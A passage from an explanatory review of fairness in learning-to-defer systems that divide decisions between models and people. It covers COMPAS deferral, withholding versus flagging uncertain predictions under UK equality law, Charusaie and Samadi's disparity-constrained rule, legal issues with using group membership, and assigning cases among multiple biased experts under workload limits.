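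The method starts from risk scores that mean the same thing in each group, so that 80% of people with a score of 0.8 reoffend in either group. For each score, it then passes on a random share of cases from the group where that score is more common, until the kept cases have the same mix of scores in both groups. Any yes-or-no rule that ignores group membership will then have the same values for the four measures in both groups. The first step requires knowing each person's group at the time of decision, which the law may not allow.

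In the following invented example, each group has 100 defendants, and the court detains those with a score of 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with score 0.2 | 70 | 40 |
| Defendants with score 0.8 | 30 | 60 |
| Cases passed on | 30 with score 0.2 | 30 with score 0.8 |
| False positive rate, model decides every case | 10% | 27% |
| False positive rate, kept cases | 16% | 16% |
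| False negative rate, model decides every case | 37% | 14% |
| False negative rate, kept cases | 25% | 25% |

Both predictive values remain 80% in each group, so all four measures are now equal on the kept cases. But the judge receives 30 low-risk defendants from group A and 30 high-risk defendants from group B. If the judge goes by the same scores, releasing the 30 from group A and detaining the 30 from group B, the final false positive rates return to their original 10% and 27%.

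Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that equal rates on the cases that are not passed on guarantee nothing about the whole process, and that the whole process still cannot equalise all four measures unless its decisions are perfect. They suggest that passing cases on is easier to defend when the next step, such as a better medical test, is very accurate. They point out that a judge deciding bail, by contrast, is prone to errors and biases.

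On COMPAS scores for 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants, the method had to pass on at least a quarter of all cases to equalise all four measures. One version passed on no Black defendants but 67% of white defendants. Most of the cases passed on had very high or very low scores, so many were cases the model could predict with high confidence. A simpler version, with two thresholds for each group, passed on fewer than 20% of cases, but it equalised only the two predictive values and treated Black defendants much more strictly. Being passed on can itself harm defendants, who may stay in jail while waiting for another hearing.

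### Withholding a prediction or showing it with a warning

When a model only advises, its designer has to choose what to do with an uncertain prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared two options under UK law. In *selective abstention*, the system withholds the prediction and the person decides unaided. In *selective friction*, the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag that warns of uncertainty.

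They measure uncertainty with entropy, which for a predicted probability *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would withhold or flag every prediction with *p* between about 0.32 and 0.68.

In the first of the paper's two hypothetical cases, a lender uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay. Groups that lenders have historically excluded often have thin or noisy credit records, so the model's predictions for them are less certain. If the system withholds uncertain predictions, applicants from these groups go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on the individual loan officer.

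In the second case, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending before sentencing. The model may be less certain about women and people from racialised communities, whose cases would then more often go to the judge without a prediction. This is harder to call a disadvantage, because judges normally decide unaided. Sargeant and colleagues accept that the effect depends on how good the judge's own decisions are.

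The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, since uncertainty also depends on data quality and the model's design. Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim. It arises when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

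A lender that withholds predictions would struggle to show this. It would need evidence that loan officers make fewer mistakes on these applications without the model, and a court would ask whether a less discriminatory option existed, such as recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups, or showing the prediction with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning on legal grounds because it keeps every applicant in the same process and gives the loan officer more information. Public bodies have a further duty to look for bias. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not checking facial recognition software for bias, although nobody had proved that the software was biased.

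The legal argument is stronger on procedure than on outcomes, because a loan officer who sees the warning can discount the prediction more for some applicants than for others. Suppose the model predicts that everyone in two groups will repay, but flags 20% of predictions in group A and 40% in group B as uncertain. An officer who rejects 30% of flagged applicants in both groups rejects 6% of group A and 12% of group B. If the officer instead rejects only 10% of flagged applicants in group A, that group's overall rejection rate falls to 2%. Field studies of judges who can overrule a risk score have looked for this kind of uneven discounting.

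Sargeant and colleagues regard this as the main danger of their preferred option. They cite Angelova and colleagues as evidence that lenders' overrides seldom help disadvantaged groups, but that study was about bail judges, so it supports the credit case less than they suggest. A fair test would also need to measure what the officer would do without the prediction. If the officer would reject 35% of the flagged applicants in group B unaided, rejecting 30% after a warning is an improvement, even though a gap remains. The paper leaves to future research whether flags lead to different override rates across groups, and whether calibrating the model for each group would spread the flags more evenly.

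Withholding a prediction can also change how people decide. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with breathing failure. The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the next six, some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. Others saw most of its correct predictions, but a message saying that the model was deferring to them replaced the wrong ones and a few correct ones.

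On the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time unaided, 50% when they saw the predictions and 55% when the system withheld them, so withholding recovered some of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who knew that a prediction had been withheld failed to give 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% when there was no AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The study did not compare groups of patients or test a warning. But if the effect were the same for everyone, a group with twice as many withheld predictions would have twice as much of this added undertreatment.

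## The best rule when disparity must stay below a limit

Some organisations need to make decisions as accurately as they can while keeping a disparity below a fixed limit. Dividing the cases between a fair model and a fair person can fail badly at this, because the way cases are divided can create a disparity that neither has alone.

### How two fair decision-makers can combine unfairly

Suppose a lender receives applications from two groups, and in each group half the applications are type p and half are type q. The model approves only type p, and the person approves only type q. Either of them alone would approve 50% of the applications in each group, which satisfies demographic parity exactly. The lender then divides the applications between the model and the person.

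| | Who decides type p | Who decides type q | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Model, who approves | Person, who approves | 100% |
| Group 0 | Person, who rejects | Model, who rejects | 0% |

The difference in approval rates rises from 0 to 100 percentage points, although the model and the person judge each type of application as before. Their approval rates were equal over all the applications in a group, but each now decides only a selected half.

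*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) gives an example in which the most accurate way to divide cases between a model and a person is unfair. There are four equally common kinds of case, two in each group, and the right answer is always yes. In group 0, the model gets only the first kind right and the person gets only the second kind right. In group 1, both get the first kind right and the second kind wrong. The model and the person therefore each have a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, so each alone satisfies equal opportunity.

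The most accurate division gives the first kind of group 0 case to the model and the second to the person. Group 0's true positive rate then rises to 100%, while group 1's stays at 50% whoever decides. Combining two decision-makers helps only where they make different mistakes, and these two do so only in group 0. Any division of cases between this model and this person that is right more than half the time is therefore unfair.

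A different model, one that always answered yes, would be both accurate and fair here. Charusaie and Samadi therefore choose the model's answers together with the rule for passing cases on. If a designer chooses the model first, it may be impossible to divide the cases in a way that meets the limit.

### Maximising accuracy under a limit

For a yes-or-no decision, the rule has three options in each case: the model says no, the model says yes, or the case goes to the person. Charusaie and Samadi look for the rule that makes the largest share of final decisions correct while keeping

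|Pr(final yes in group 1) − Pr(final yes in group 0)| ≤ *δ*

where *δ* is the limit, say 0.05. The designer sets the limit directly, instead of trying many weights for a fairness penalty as Madras and colleagues did. The same approach can limit gaps in true positive or false positive rates, the error rate for one kind of answer, or the share of cases the person has to handle. It can also apply several limits at once.

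The best rule is hard to find if it must be *deterministic*, meaning it always treats identical cases the same way. Charusaie and Samadi proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Their proof concerns a limit on the share of cases passed on, but they describe the difficulty as general. The problem resembles the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of objects without exceeding a weight limit.

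For example, suppose a person has time for 40% of all cases, and three kinds of case are worth passing to them. The first makes up 30% of all cases, and the person is 12 percentage points more accurate on it than the model. The other two make up 20% each, and the person is 10 points more accurate on them. Passing on the first kind raises overall accuracy by 3.6 points but leaves too little time for all of either other kind. Passing on the other two raises it by 4 points. Checking every combination is easy with three kinds, but the number of combinations doubles with each kind added.

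Randomising makes the problem easy because nobody has to search through combinations. The rule can start with the kind that gains the most accuracy per case and continue until the time runs out. Here, it passes on all of the first kind and a random half of one of the others, which is exactly 40% of the cases and raises accuracy by 4.6 points.

The hardness result in *Who Should Predict?* has a different source, because it applies to linear models and linear rules for passing cases on. Charusaie and Samadi allow rules of any form, and their version is hard because of how the cases are distributed.

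### A lemma from hypothesis testing

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved a similar problem in 1933. They wanted a test that detects as many real effects as possible while keeping false alarms below a set rate. Their lemma shows that the best test computes how much more likely each possible observation is if the effect is real than if it is not, and raises the alarm when this ratio exceeds a cutoff set by the permitted rate of false alarms. As in the knapsack example, the test takes the observations with the most detection per false alarm first, until it reaches the permitted rate.

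Charusaie and Samadi extended the lemma from two options to any number, and from one limit to several. With one limit, every option in every case gets a score:

chance that the decision is right − *k* × contribution to the disparity

The rule picks the option with the highest score. The multiplier *k* is the same for every case and sets how much accuracy the rule gives up to reduce the disparity. If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier.

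Such a rule is the best one when it meets the limit exactly and *k* is not negative. By construction, no other rule has a higher average score, but a rule that was more accurate and had no more disparity would have one. Charusaie and Samadi also proved the converse, that every best rule that meets the limit exactly has this form, except perhaps on cases with zero probability. The theorem requires the limit to lie strictly inside the range of achievable disparities.

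Randomisation is needed only when options tie. Suppose a person is always right but can take only 30% of cases, and the recorded facts don't help the model, so it is wrong half the time. If the penalty for passing a case to the person is below 0.5, the best rule passes every case, and if it is above 0.5, the best rule passes none. At exactly 0.5 the options tie, and a rule that passes a random 30% of cases has an error rate of 35%, compared with 50% for the model alone. A designer who only adjusted the penalty would never find this rule. Charusaie and Samadi use an example of this kind to criticise earlier methods that rely on penalties.

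### Tuning the multiplier on past cases

The algorithm needs past cases with the recorded facts, each person's group, the human decision and the correct answer. For a limit on the difference in approval rates, it works as follows:

1. Split the past cases into a training set and a validation set.
2. On the training set, fit models that estimate three chances for any case: that the right answer is yes, that the person will decide correctly, and that the person will say yes.
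3. Choose a value of *k*, apply the resulting rule to the validation set, and measure the disparity in the final decisions.
4. Find the smallest *k* that brings the disparity down to the limit. Raising *k* never increases the disparity, so a simple search in one dimension is enough.
5. If the disparity jumps past the limit at that *k*, break the ties at random. For example, if it drops from 0.07 to 0.03 when the limit is 0.05, use the option that gives 0.07 half the time.

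Because either group might have the higher approval rate, the designer checks the limit in both directions. If no value of *k* is strict enough, the algorithm reports that the limit cannot be met. With more than one limit, it tries every combination of multipliers, which takes much longer.

Steps 3 to 5 involve no retraining, so an agency that tightened its limit from five percentage points to three could keep the estimates from step 2 and search for a new *k*.

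A rule that meets the disparity limit on the validation set may slightly exceed it on new cases. Charusaie and Samadi proved that, with high probability, the excess is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of validation cases, so four times as many cases would about halve it. The second comes from errors in the estimated chances, and more validation cases would not reduce it. An agency that must not exceed 0.05 should therefore tune the rule to a somewhat lower limit.

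Charusaie and Samadi show that information is lost when each past case is labelled "keep" or "pass on", according to who got it right, and a model is trained to predict the label. Suppose the recorded facts don't help tell cases apart, and a case is labelled "pass on" only if the person was right and the model was wrong. In the first of two courts, the person is right in every case and the model is right in two-thirds of them. In the second, only the person is right in a third of cases and only the model is right in the rest. Both courts label a third of their cases "pass on". The best rule passes every case to the person in the first court and none in the second, where passing on every case would double the error rate from one-third to two-thirds.

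### The rule for demographic parity

In the formulas below, *x* is the recorded facts of a case, including group membership. *Y* is the right answer and *M* is the person's answer, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The number *s* is 1 divided by group 1's share of all cases for applicants in group 1, and −1 divided by group 0's share for applicants in group 0. The number *k* is positive when group 1 has the higher approval rate.

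If the model decides the case, it says yes when

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *x*) > (1 + *ks*) / 2

and no when the chance is lower. The case goes to the person when

Pr(*M* = *Y* | *x*) − *ks* × Pr(*M* = 1 | *x*) > max{Pr(*Y* = 0 | *x*), Pr(*Y* = 1 | *x*) − *ks*}

The left side is the score for passing the case on, and the right side is the higher of the model's scores for no and for yes. A yes from the model and a likely yes from the person both lose points in group 1 and gain points in group 0.

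With two groups of equal size, *s* is 2 or −2. If *k* = 0.05, then *ks* is +0.1 in group 1 and −0.1 in group 0, so the model approves someone in group 1 only if yes has at least a 55% chance of being right, and someone in group 0 only if that chance is at least 45%. Suppose two applicants differ only in their group. For both, yes has a 44% chance of being right, and the person deciding has a 60% chance of being correct and an 80% chance of saying yes.

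| Score for each option | Without a limit | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says no | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Model says yes | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Person decides | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Highest score | Person decides | Model says no | Person decides |

Without a limit on disparity, the person, who is the most likely to be right, decides both applications. With the limit, the model rejects the applicant from group 1, while the person still decides on the applicant from group 0, who has an 80% chance of approval.

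The multiplier determines how many correct decisions the rule will give up for each approval it removes. Out of 100 such applications from group 1, the person would decide 60 correctly and approve 80. The model decides 56 correctly and approves none. Keeping these cases with the model therefore loses four correct decisions and removes 80 approvals, or 0.05 correct decisions lost per approval removed. At *ks* = 0.1, the rule accepts any loss below 0.1 per approval removed, so it leaves these cases with the model.

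*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) cites proofs that even without a person in the process, the most accurate rule under demographic parity uses a separate threshold for each group, and that the same holds when true positive rates or false positive rates have to match. With a person, the adjustment also depends on how often that person would approve the case. Suppose a stricter person were also right 60% of the time but approved only 20% of these applications. The score for passing the group 1 case to that person would then be 0.58, and the case would go to them after all.

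The rule for equal opportunity counts only correct approvals. In the example, the person's overall figures imply that 42 of the 80 approvals are correct. With an adjustment also of 0.1, the score for passing the group 1 case to the person would drop from 0.60 to 0.558 instead of 0.52. The model would still keep the case, but by a small margin.

Charusaie and Samadi also give a version for when the applicant's group is not on record, which estimates the group from the other facts. If the person's answers depend only on those facts, at *k* = 0.05 the case above stays with the model when the applicant is more than 75% likely to belong to group 1, and goes to the person otherwise. This version treats some applicants as members of a group they do not belong to.

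All these calculations assume that the person's accuracy and approval rate stay the same when the rule changes which cases they receive. However, *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found in a study of 226 people that accuracy changed with the mix of cases passed on.

### Tests on three data sets

The first test used COMPAS data on 7,214 defendants. For 1,000 of them, the researchers had assessments from people who had read a description of the defendant and predicted whether he or she would reoffend within two years. These assessments are an improvement on the simulated judges in earlier COMPAS experiments, although reading a description is much easier than deciding a real bail case. The researchers measured the difference in positive predictions between white and non-white defendants and averaged the results over ten runs.

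They compared their method with two others. One was the 2018 method of Madras and colleagues, with a penalty for breaches of demographic parity, tried at 100 different weights. The other trained a model with Mozannar and Sontag's loss and shifted its scores afterwards. The new method reached lower disparities than either, but it was not necessarily more accurate when disparity did not matter. This is unsurprising, because when the limit is loose enough, *k* is zero and all three methods optimise only for accuracy.

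The second test, ACSIncome, used 1.6 million records from the American Community Survey to predict income. These records contain no human decisions, so Charusaie and Samadi simulated an expert whose predictions were correct for 85% of white people and 60% of non-white people. They set a limit on violations of equalized odds, and the violations stayed within it on new data. Relaxing the limit from 0.025 to 0.2 raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, and accuracy stayed close to 87% throughout.

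That is a small loss, but it depends on the data and the simulated expert. The test also included no competing methods, so it shows that the algorithm can keep disparity below a limit, but not that it does so more accurately than other methods.

The conference version of the paper adds a test on 24,802 tweets, a collection similar to the one Mozannar and Sontag used. Charusaie and Samadi used an existing model to detect African-American dialect, then required that the share of tweets classed as hate speech differ between dialects by at most 0.1, and the share classed as offensive by at most 0.01. The algorithm met both limits on new tweets. It was less accurate than learning to defer without limits, and stricter limits reduced accuracy further.

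With the strict limit on offensive tweets, the combined decisions closely resembled the human ones. Charusaie and Samadi interpret this as a strategy that leaves the judgement to people when a tweet is in African-American dialect, and otherwise uses adjusted model scores or a mixture of model and person. An explicit limit can prevent a gap from widening as it did in Mozannar and Sontag's results, but only for the rate it covers, so limiting the gap in the share of tweets flagged does not limit the gap in false positive rates.

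*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), by contrast, states that its method has no explicit fairness constraint.

### Using group membership to choose who decides

In the lending example, one applicant is certain to be rejected while another with an identical record has an 80% chance of approval, solely because the two belong to different groups. Many people would call this discrimination, and in some settings it would probably meet the legal definition.

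In the United Kingdom, the rule would risk a claim of direct discrimination under the Equality Act. Sargeant and colleagues stress that, apart from narrow statutory exceptions, good intentions cannot justify such discrimination. They quote the judge Lady Hale, who said the law "admits of no defence", "however benign the motives". The rule for demographic parity is more exposed to such a claim than a neutral uncertainty threshold, because *s* is simply a number assigned to each group.

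The version that estimates group membership is not clearly safer. British courts have generally required a very close match between a proxy and the protected characteristic before treating them as equivalent, and an estimate based on other facts may not match closely enough. But this estimate is designed to stand in for group membership, while uncertainty is only loosely related to it. Even separate uncertainty thresholds for each group, one of the alternatives to withholding predictions, would need their own defence against a claim of direct discrimination.

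American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which includes deliberately using race or sex in a decision, from *disparate impact*, which concerns neutral practices that harm one group more than another. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2019 that anti-discrimination law often aims to prevent any consideration of race, but that it was not entirely clear how the law applied to an algorithm that uses race to correct biased information. The Supreme Court has since made such uses harder to defend by ruling against admissions programmes that considered applicants' race, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). A public court that used race to decide which defendants see a judge would have to show that the practice was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test that governments seldom pass.

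The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race or sex. The model's part of the rule, with its cutoffs of 55% and 45%, looks very much like what that law forbids.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, which includes reading it, unless an exception applies. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Measuring disparity on a validation set fits that purpose fairly well, but looking up each applicant's ethnicity to choose who decides the case is harder to justify on that basis. The Racial Equality Directive also bans direct discrimination in areas such as employment and access to services, although it lets member states adopt measures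 to compensate for disadvantages linked to race or ethnic origin.

The moral case against the rule is independent of these statutes. An applicant from group 1 could reasonably object that a person would have considered the application if the applicant had belonged to group 0. The applicant from group 0 gains nothing, since a person would have considered that application anyway. In this example, the rule narrows the gap only by rejecting more people from group 1, and it makes decisions about them less accurate.

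But a rule that ignores group membership can preserve the biases of the people it relies on. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. Only an algorithm that uses race can detect that those students later get better grades than their letters suggest, and adjust its predictions.

The same reasoning applies to choosing who decides. Suppose a person, like the simulated expert in the income test, is right in 85% of cases in group 1 and 60% in group 0, while a model is right in 70% of cases in both groups. Suppose also that the groups are equal in size and that the other recorded facts give no information about group membership.

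| | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 0 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that ignores group: pass on every case | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |
| Rule that uses group: pass on group 1 only | 85% | 70% | 77.5% |

A rule that ignores group membership passes every case to the person, because the person is right 72.5% of the time on average, which is better than the model. The rule that uses group membership protects group 0 from a person who judges its members badly, without harming group 1.

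This defence is strongest when group membership is used to estimate how reliable each decision-maker is. Charusaie and Samadi's formulas also use group membership in the term *ks*, which raises or lowers the score for a yes even when the estimates are the same for both groups, as in the lending example. A designer who accepts the first use but objects to the second could set *k* to zero. The system would then have no guaranteed limit on disparity, and the first use would still need a legal justification.

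Some disparities may shrink without any adjustment by group. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of pretrial release in New York, which found that ranking defendants by risk more accurately could, in principle, reduce the number jailed by 42% with no increase in crime. Most of the benefit would go to Black and Hispanic defendants, because they made up most of the people in jail. An agency that cannot lawfully use group membership could therefore first make its risk ranking more accurate, then measure how much disparity remains.

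An explicit rule at least makes the choice visible. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms force organisations to state how much of one goal they will give up for another, and *k* is such a statement. A regulator could use it to judge whether the exchange is reasonable, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it as unusually clear evidence that group membership affected the decision. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* warns that the pattern of cases passed on in a loan system could reveal demographic information. In the lending example, even without the formula, anyone who knew an applicant's other details and saw the file go to a loan officer could infer the applicant's group.

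## Choosing among several people with different biases

Most courts, hospitals and moderation teams employ many people who are accurate on different cases and biased against different groups. A team gives the designer more ways to reduce a disparity, since a case that one person tends to misjudge can go to a colleague. But the designer has to estimate each person's errors separately and decide how to divide the cases among them.

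### Matching defendants to judges

The choice of person can change outcomes even when no model makes decisions. In *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making*, Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez (2018) matched defendants to judges instead of assigning them at random. They assumed that every judge sees the same accurate estimate of a defendant's risk, but that each judge detains defendants whose risk is above a personal threshold, which may differ by the defendant's race.

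Suppose a judge detains white defendants with a risk above 60% and Black defendants with a risk above 50%. At a 55% risk, the judge would detain a Black defendant but release a white one. The judge would detain both at 80% and release both at 30%. The algorithm can therefore send this judge cases in which the bias makes no difference.

Each judge takes at most one case per round. Valera and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS data with 20 cases per round and 60 simulated judges, because the data did not identify the real ones. Matching judges to cases produced better decisions than random assignment, when crimes prevented were weighed against the cost of detention. It also produced a smaller gap in release rates. Matching could limit the gap even when half of the judges were biased, and it worked best when the pool included both harsh and lenient judges.

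These results depend on every judge using the same risk estimate. If the algorithm also has each judge's threshold, choosing the judge amounts to choosing the outcome. Courts assign judges at random partly to prevent this. The model also leaves out anything that one judge notices and another misses.

### Weighting a panel of people

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, let people differ in skill as well as bias. For each case, their method gives every person, and the classifier, a weight between 0 and 1. It adds up the weights of everyone who answers yes, with the classifier contributing its weight times its predicted probability. If the total is *x*, then

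Pr(yes) = *e*<sup>*x*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*x*</sup> + *e*<sup>1 − *x*</sup>)

and the final answer is yes when *x* exceeds 0.5. Suppose three moderators have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a post, and the classifier has none. If only the first calls the post offensive, *x* is 0.7 and the probability is 60%, so the system flags the post. If only the other two do, *x* is 0.3, the probability is 40%, and the post stays up. Another kind of post would have different weights.

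Training adjusts the classifier and the weights together to minimise

*α*₁ × classifier's loss + *α*₂ × loss of the combined answer

where the second loss is −log of the probability given to the correct answer. When the correct answer is yes, training raises the weights of the people who said yes, and when it is no, training lowers them. The designer can increase *α*₂ gradually, which gives the classifier time to learn something before it competes with the people.

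In an artificial test with three clusters of cases, a classifier alone was right 67% of the time because it could separate only one cluster. Joint training reached 100% by sending each of the other two clusters to the simulated expert who knew it. However, *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) notes that later work found this approach inconsistent. Mozannar and Sontag found the same fault in the 2018 mixture loss.

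### Two ways to protect the worse-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Keswani and colleagues offer two alternatives. The *balanced* version minimises the sum of the groups' average losses, so each group counts equally. The *minimax* version minimises the average loss of the group with the higher loss. The table shows three invented solutions for data in which group A makes up 80% of cases.

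| | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | Average over all cases | Sum of group losses | Higher group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.28** | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Solution 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 | **0.70** | 0.40 |
| Solution 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.76 | **0.38** |

Ordinary training picks solution 1, balanced training picks solution 2, and minimax training picks solution 3. Ordinary training does not use people's group membership, and the other two need it only during training.

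Keswani and colleagues state a theorem that, with two groups, the gap in loss is no larger under the minimax solution than under the ordinary one. Minimax training cannot make the highest group loss greater than it is under ordinary training. But ordinary training gives the lowest possible average loss, so if minimax training lowers the worse-off group's loss, it cannot also lower the other group's. Part of the narrowing may therefore come from the better-off group doing worse. For example, moving from solution 2 to solution 3 lowers group B's loss by only 0.02 and raises group A's by 0.08.

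The proof is incomplete because minimax training can reverse which group has the higher loss. Suppose group A makes up 90% of cases and only two solutions exist. The first has losses of 0.20 for group A and 0.60 for group B, and the second has losses of 0.50 and 0. Ordinary training picks the first and minimax training picks the second, so the difference between the groups' losses grows from 0.40 to 0.50. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), a compromise between the two solutions always exists and the theorem holds. Neural networks, which the researchers used in their next experiment, do not guarantee such a compromise. Even where the theorem holds, it concerns average loss, and two groups with equal average losses can still have different false positive rates.

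Asking everyone about every case would be expensive, so the method can draw a small committee at random, favouring people with high weights. It can also include a cost for each person consulted. To avoid relying on one excellent person, the method randomly ignores each person's answer some of the time during training (*dropout*). This spreads the weights more evenly but does not limit anyone's caseload.

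### Simulated moderators

The main experiment used about 25,000 Twitter posts, of which a dialect model classed 36% as African-American English. The task was to identify hateful or offensive posts. Keswani and colleagues simulated 20 moderators, 15 of them biased against African-American English and five biased the other way. Each moderator's accuracy was between 60% and 100% on the favoured dialect. On the other dialect, it was at least 60% but no higher than on the favoured one. The table gives average accuracy over 100 runs, each with new moderators.

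| | All posts | African-American English | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Five moderators chosen at random | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The same few most accurate moderators every time | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Joint training | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Joint training, balanced | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Joint training, minimax | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Minimax with committees of five | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

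The classifier was less accurate on posts in other dialects, so minimax training helped most on those posts. It reduced the accuracy gap from ten percentage points to one, while ordinary joint training reduced it to eight.

Minimax training was also six points more accurate overall than ordinary training, which is odd because ordinary training is designed to minimize average loss. Either ordinary training stopped well short of its best solution, or a low loss did not translate into high accuracy. The fairness objective may therefore account for less of the improvement than it appears to in the table.

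A simple majority vote of all 20 moderators might have done as well. If their errors are independent, as the description of the simulation implies, that vote would be right about 99% of the time overall and 98% on African-American English. The result for committees of five is more impressive, because five moderators chosen at random did much worse.

Accuracy by dialect also does not show what kinds of mistakes the system makes. On a similar collection of tweets, Mozannar and Sontag found that the share of harmless posts flagged differed greatly between dialects, but Keswani and colleagues do not report this rate.

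### Real crowdworkers

In a test with real people, the researchers paid 170 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label 1,471 of the posts. About ten workers labelled each post. The workers' accuracy averaged 77% and ranged from 38% to 98%. The direction of their bias also varied. 92 workers were more accurate on other dialects, by 8.5 percentage points on average, and 75 were more accurate on African-American English, by 7.1 points on average.

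| | All posts | African-American English | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Joint training | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Joint training, balanced | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Joint training, minimax | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Joint training was seven points more accurate than the classifier, compared with three points in the simulation. But minimax training added nothing, though it had added six points in the simulation. The gap between dialects stayed at four points but changed direction, so the system that used people did worse on African-American English than on other dialects, although accuracy rose on both. Each figure is uncertain by 2 to 5 points, so the exact size of the gap is unclear.

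A majority vote of the workers who labelled each post was right about 87% of the time, slightly more often than any version of the method. Small committees did badly, and the system needed to draw about 60 people to match the classifier alone. Missing labels may explain part of this, because a committee of 60 chosen without regard to who had labelled a post would include only three or four people who had.

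The workers had also labelled too few posts for anyone to learn their strengths in detail. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, count an average of 87 posts per worker. They knew of only one other public data set of real decisions suitable for choosing among several people, 4,374 chest X-rays read by 22 experts.

Leitão and colleagues point out that this is also a problem in workplaces, because if every analyst in a team of ten reviewed every case to produce training data, the team would get through a tenth as many cases. Keswani and colleagues' method can work with missing answers, but it becomes unreliable when, for example, only senior staff have seen the hard cases.

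### Putting a limit on each person's workload

Without a limit on how many cases each person gets, a method that looks for the best person for each case can send nearly all of them to the same few people. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes this imbalance as common in practice. For example, if one fraud analyst is better than everyone else on every case, the method would send every case to that analyst, who couldn't review them all.

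Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved that the most accurate rule under capacity limits subtracts a fixed penalty for each person from their chance of being right, then picks the person with the highest result. The penalty reflects how scarce that person's time is. In their method for cases that arrive one at a time, the penalty rises when someone has received more than their share of cases and falls when they have received less.

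Suppose two caseworkers can each take half the cases, and groups A and B are the same size. The first caseworker is right on 90% of cases in group A and 85% in group B, and the second on 85% and 60%. Subtracting a penalty of 0.10 from the first caseworker's accuracy gives a score of 0.80 on group A, below the second caseworker's 0.85, and 0.75 on group B, above the second's 0.60. The first caseworker therefore takes all of group B, where the advantage is larger.

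| | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 87.5% | 72.5% | 80% |
| Best assignment with equal workloads | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Here the most accurate assignment also closes the gap between the groups, but the rule doesn't guarantee this because Wu and colleagues include no fairness constraint. If the better caseworker's advantage had been larger in group A, the rule would have assigned group A to that caseworker and left group B with the weaker one.

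Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, set a separate limit on how many cases each analyst can receive in each batch, such as a day's work. The limits can change without retraining when someone is ill or on holiday. The method needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, because a single model learns from the whole team's records and takes the analyst's identity as an input. An optimisation program then assigns the whole batch at once.

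They tested it with nine simulated fraud analysts, each with about 2,900 past decisions. The method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average and significantly outperformed an earlier multi-expert method in five of six settings. In the sixth, where wrongly rejecting an honest customer cost very little, it did no better than random assignment. The analysts' errors depended on the details of each case, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate. The team left fairness between groups of customers to future work. *FiFAR* provides data for testing this kind of fairness, with 50 simulated analysts who have limited time. Some of them are especially likely to reject honest customers aged 50 or over.

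### Sharing medical images with clinicians

The medical imaging system of Zhang and colleagues, which uses a gate to select clinicians and specialised models for each image, also limits clinicians' total workload. The researchers first train a shared model, giving extra weight to difficult images and to groups whose losses differ most from the overall pattern. They then add the specialised models on top of it, and finally train the gate together with a network that combines the chosen answers. This last step requires a minimum share of the work to go to the AI models. When the gate selects both a clinician and a model for an image, the clinician contributes to the answer but does not have the final say.

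The workload limit applies to the average over the whole data set, so one clinician could still receive too many images, or all the work could arrive on the same day.

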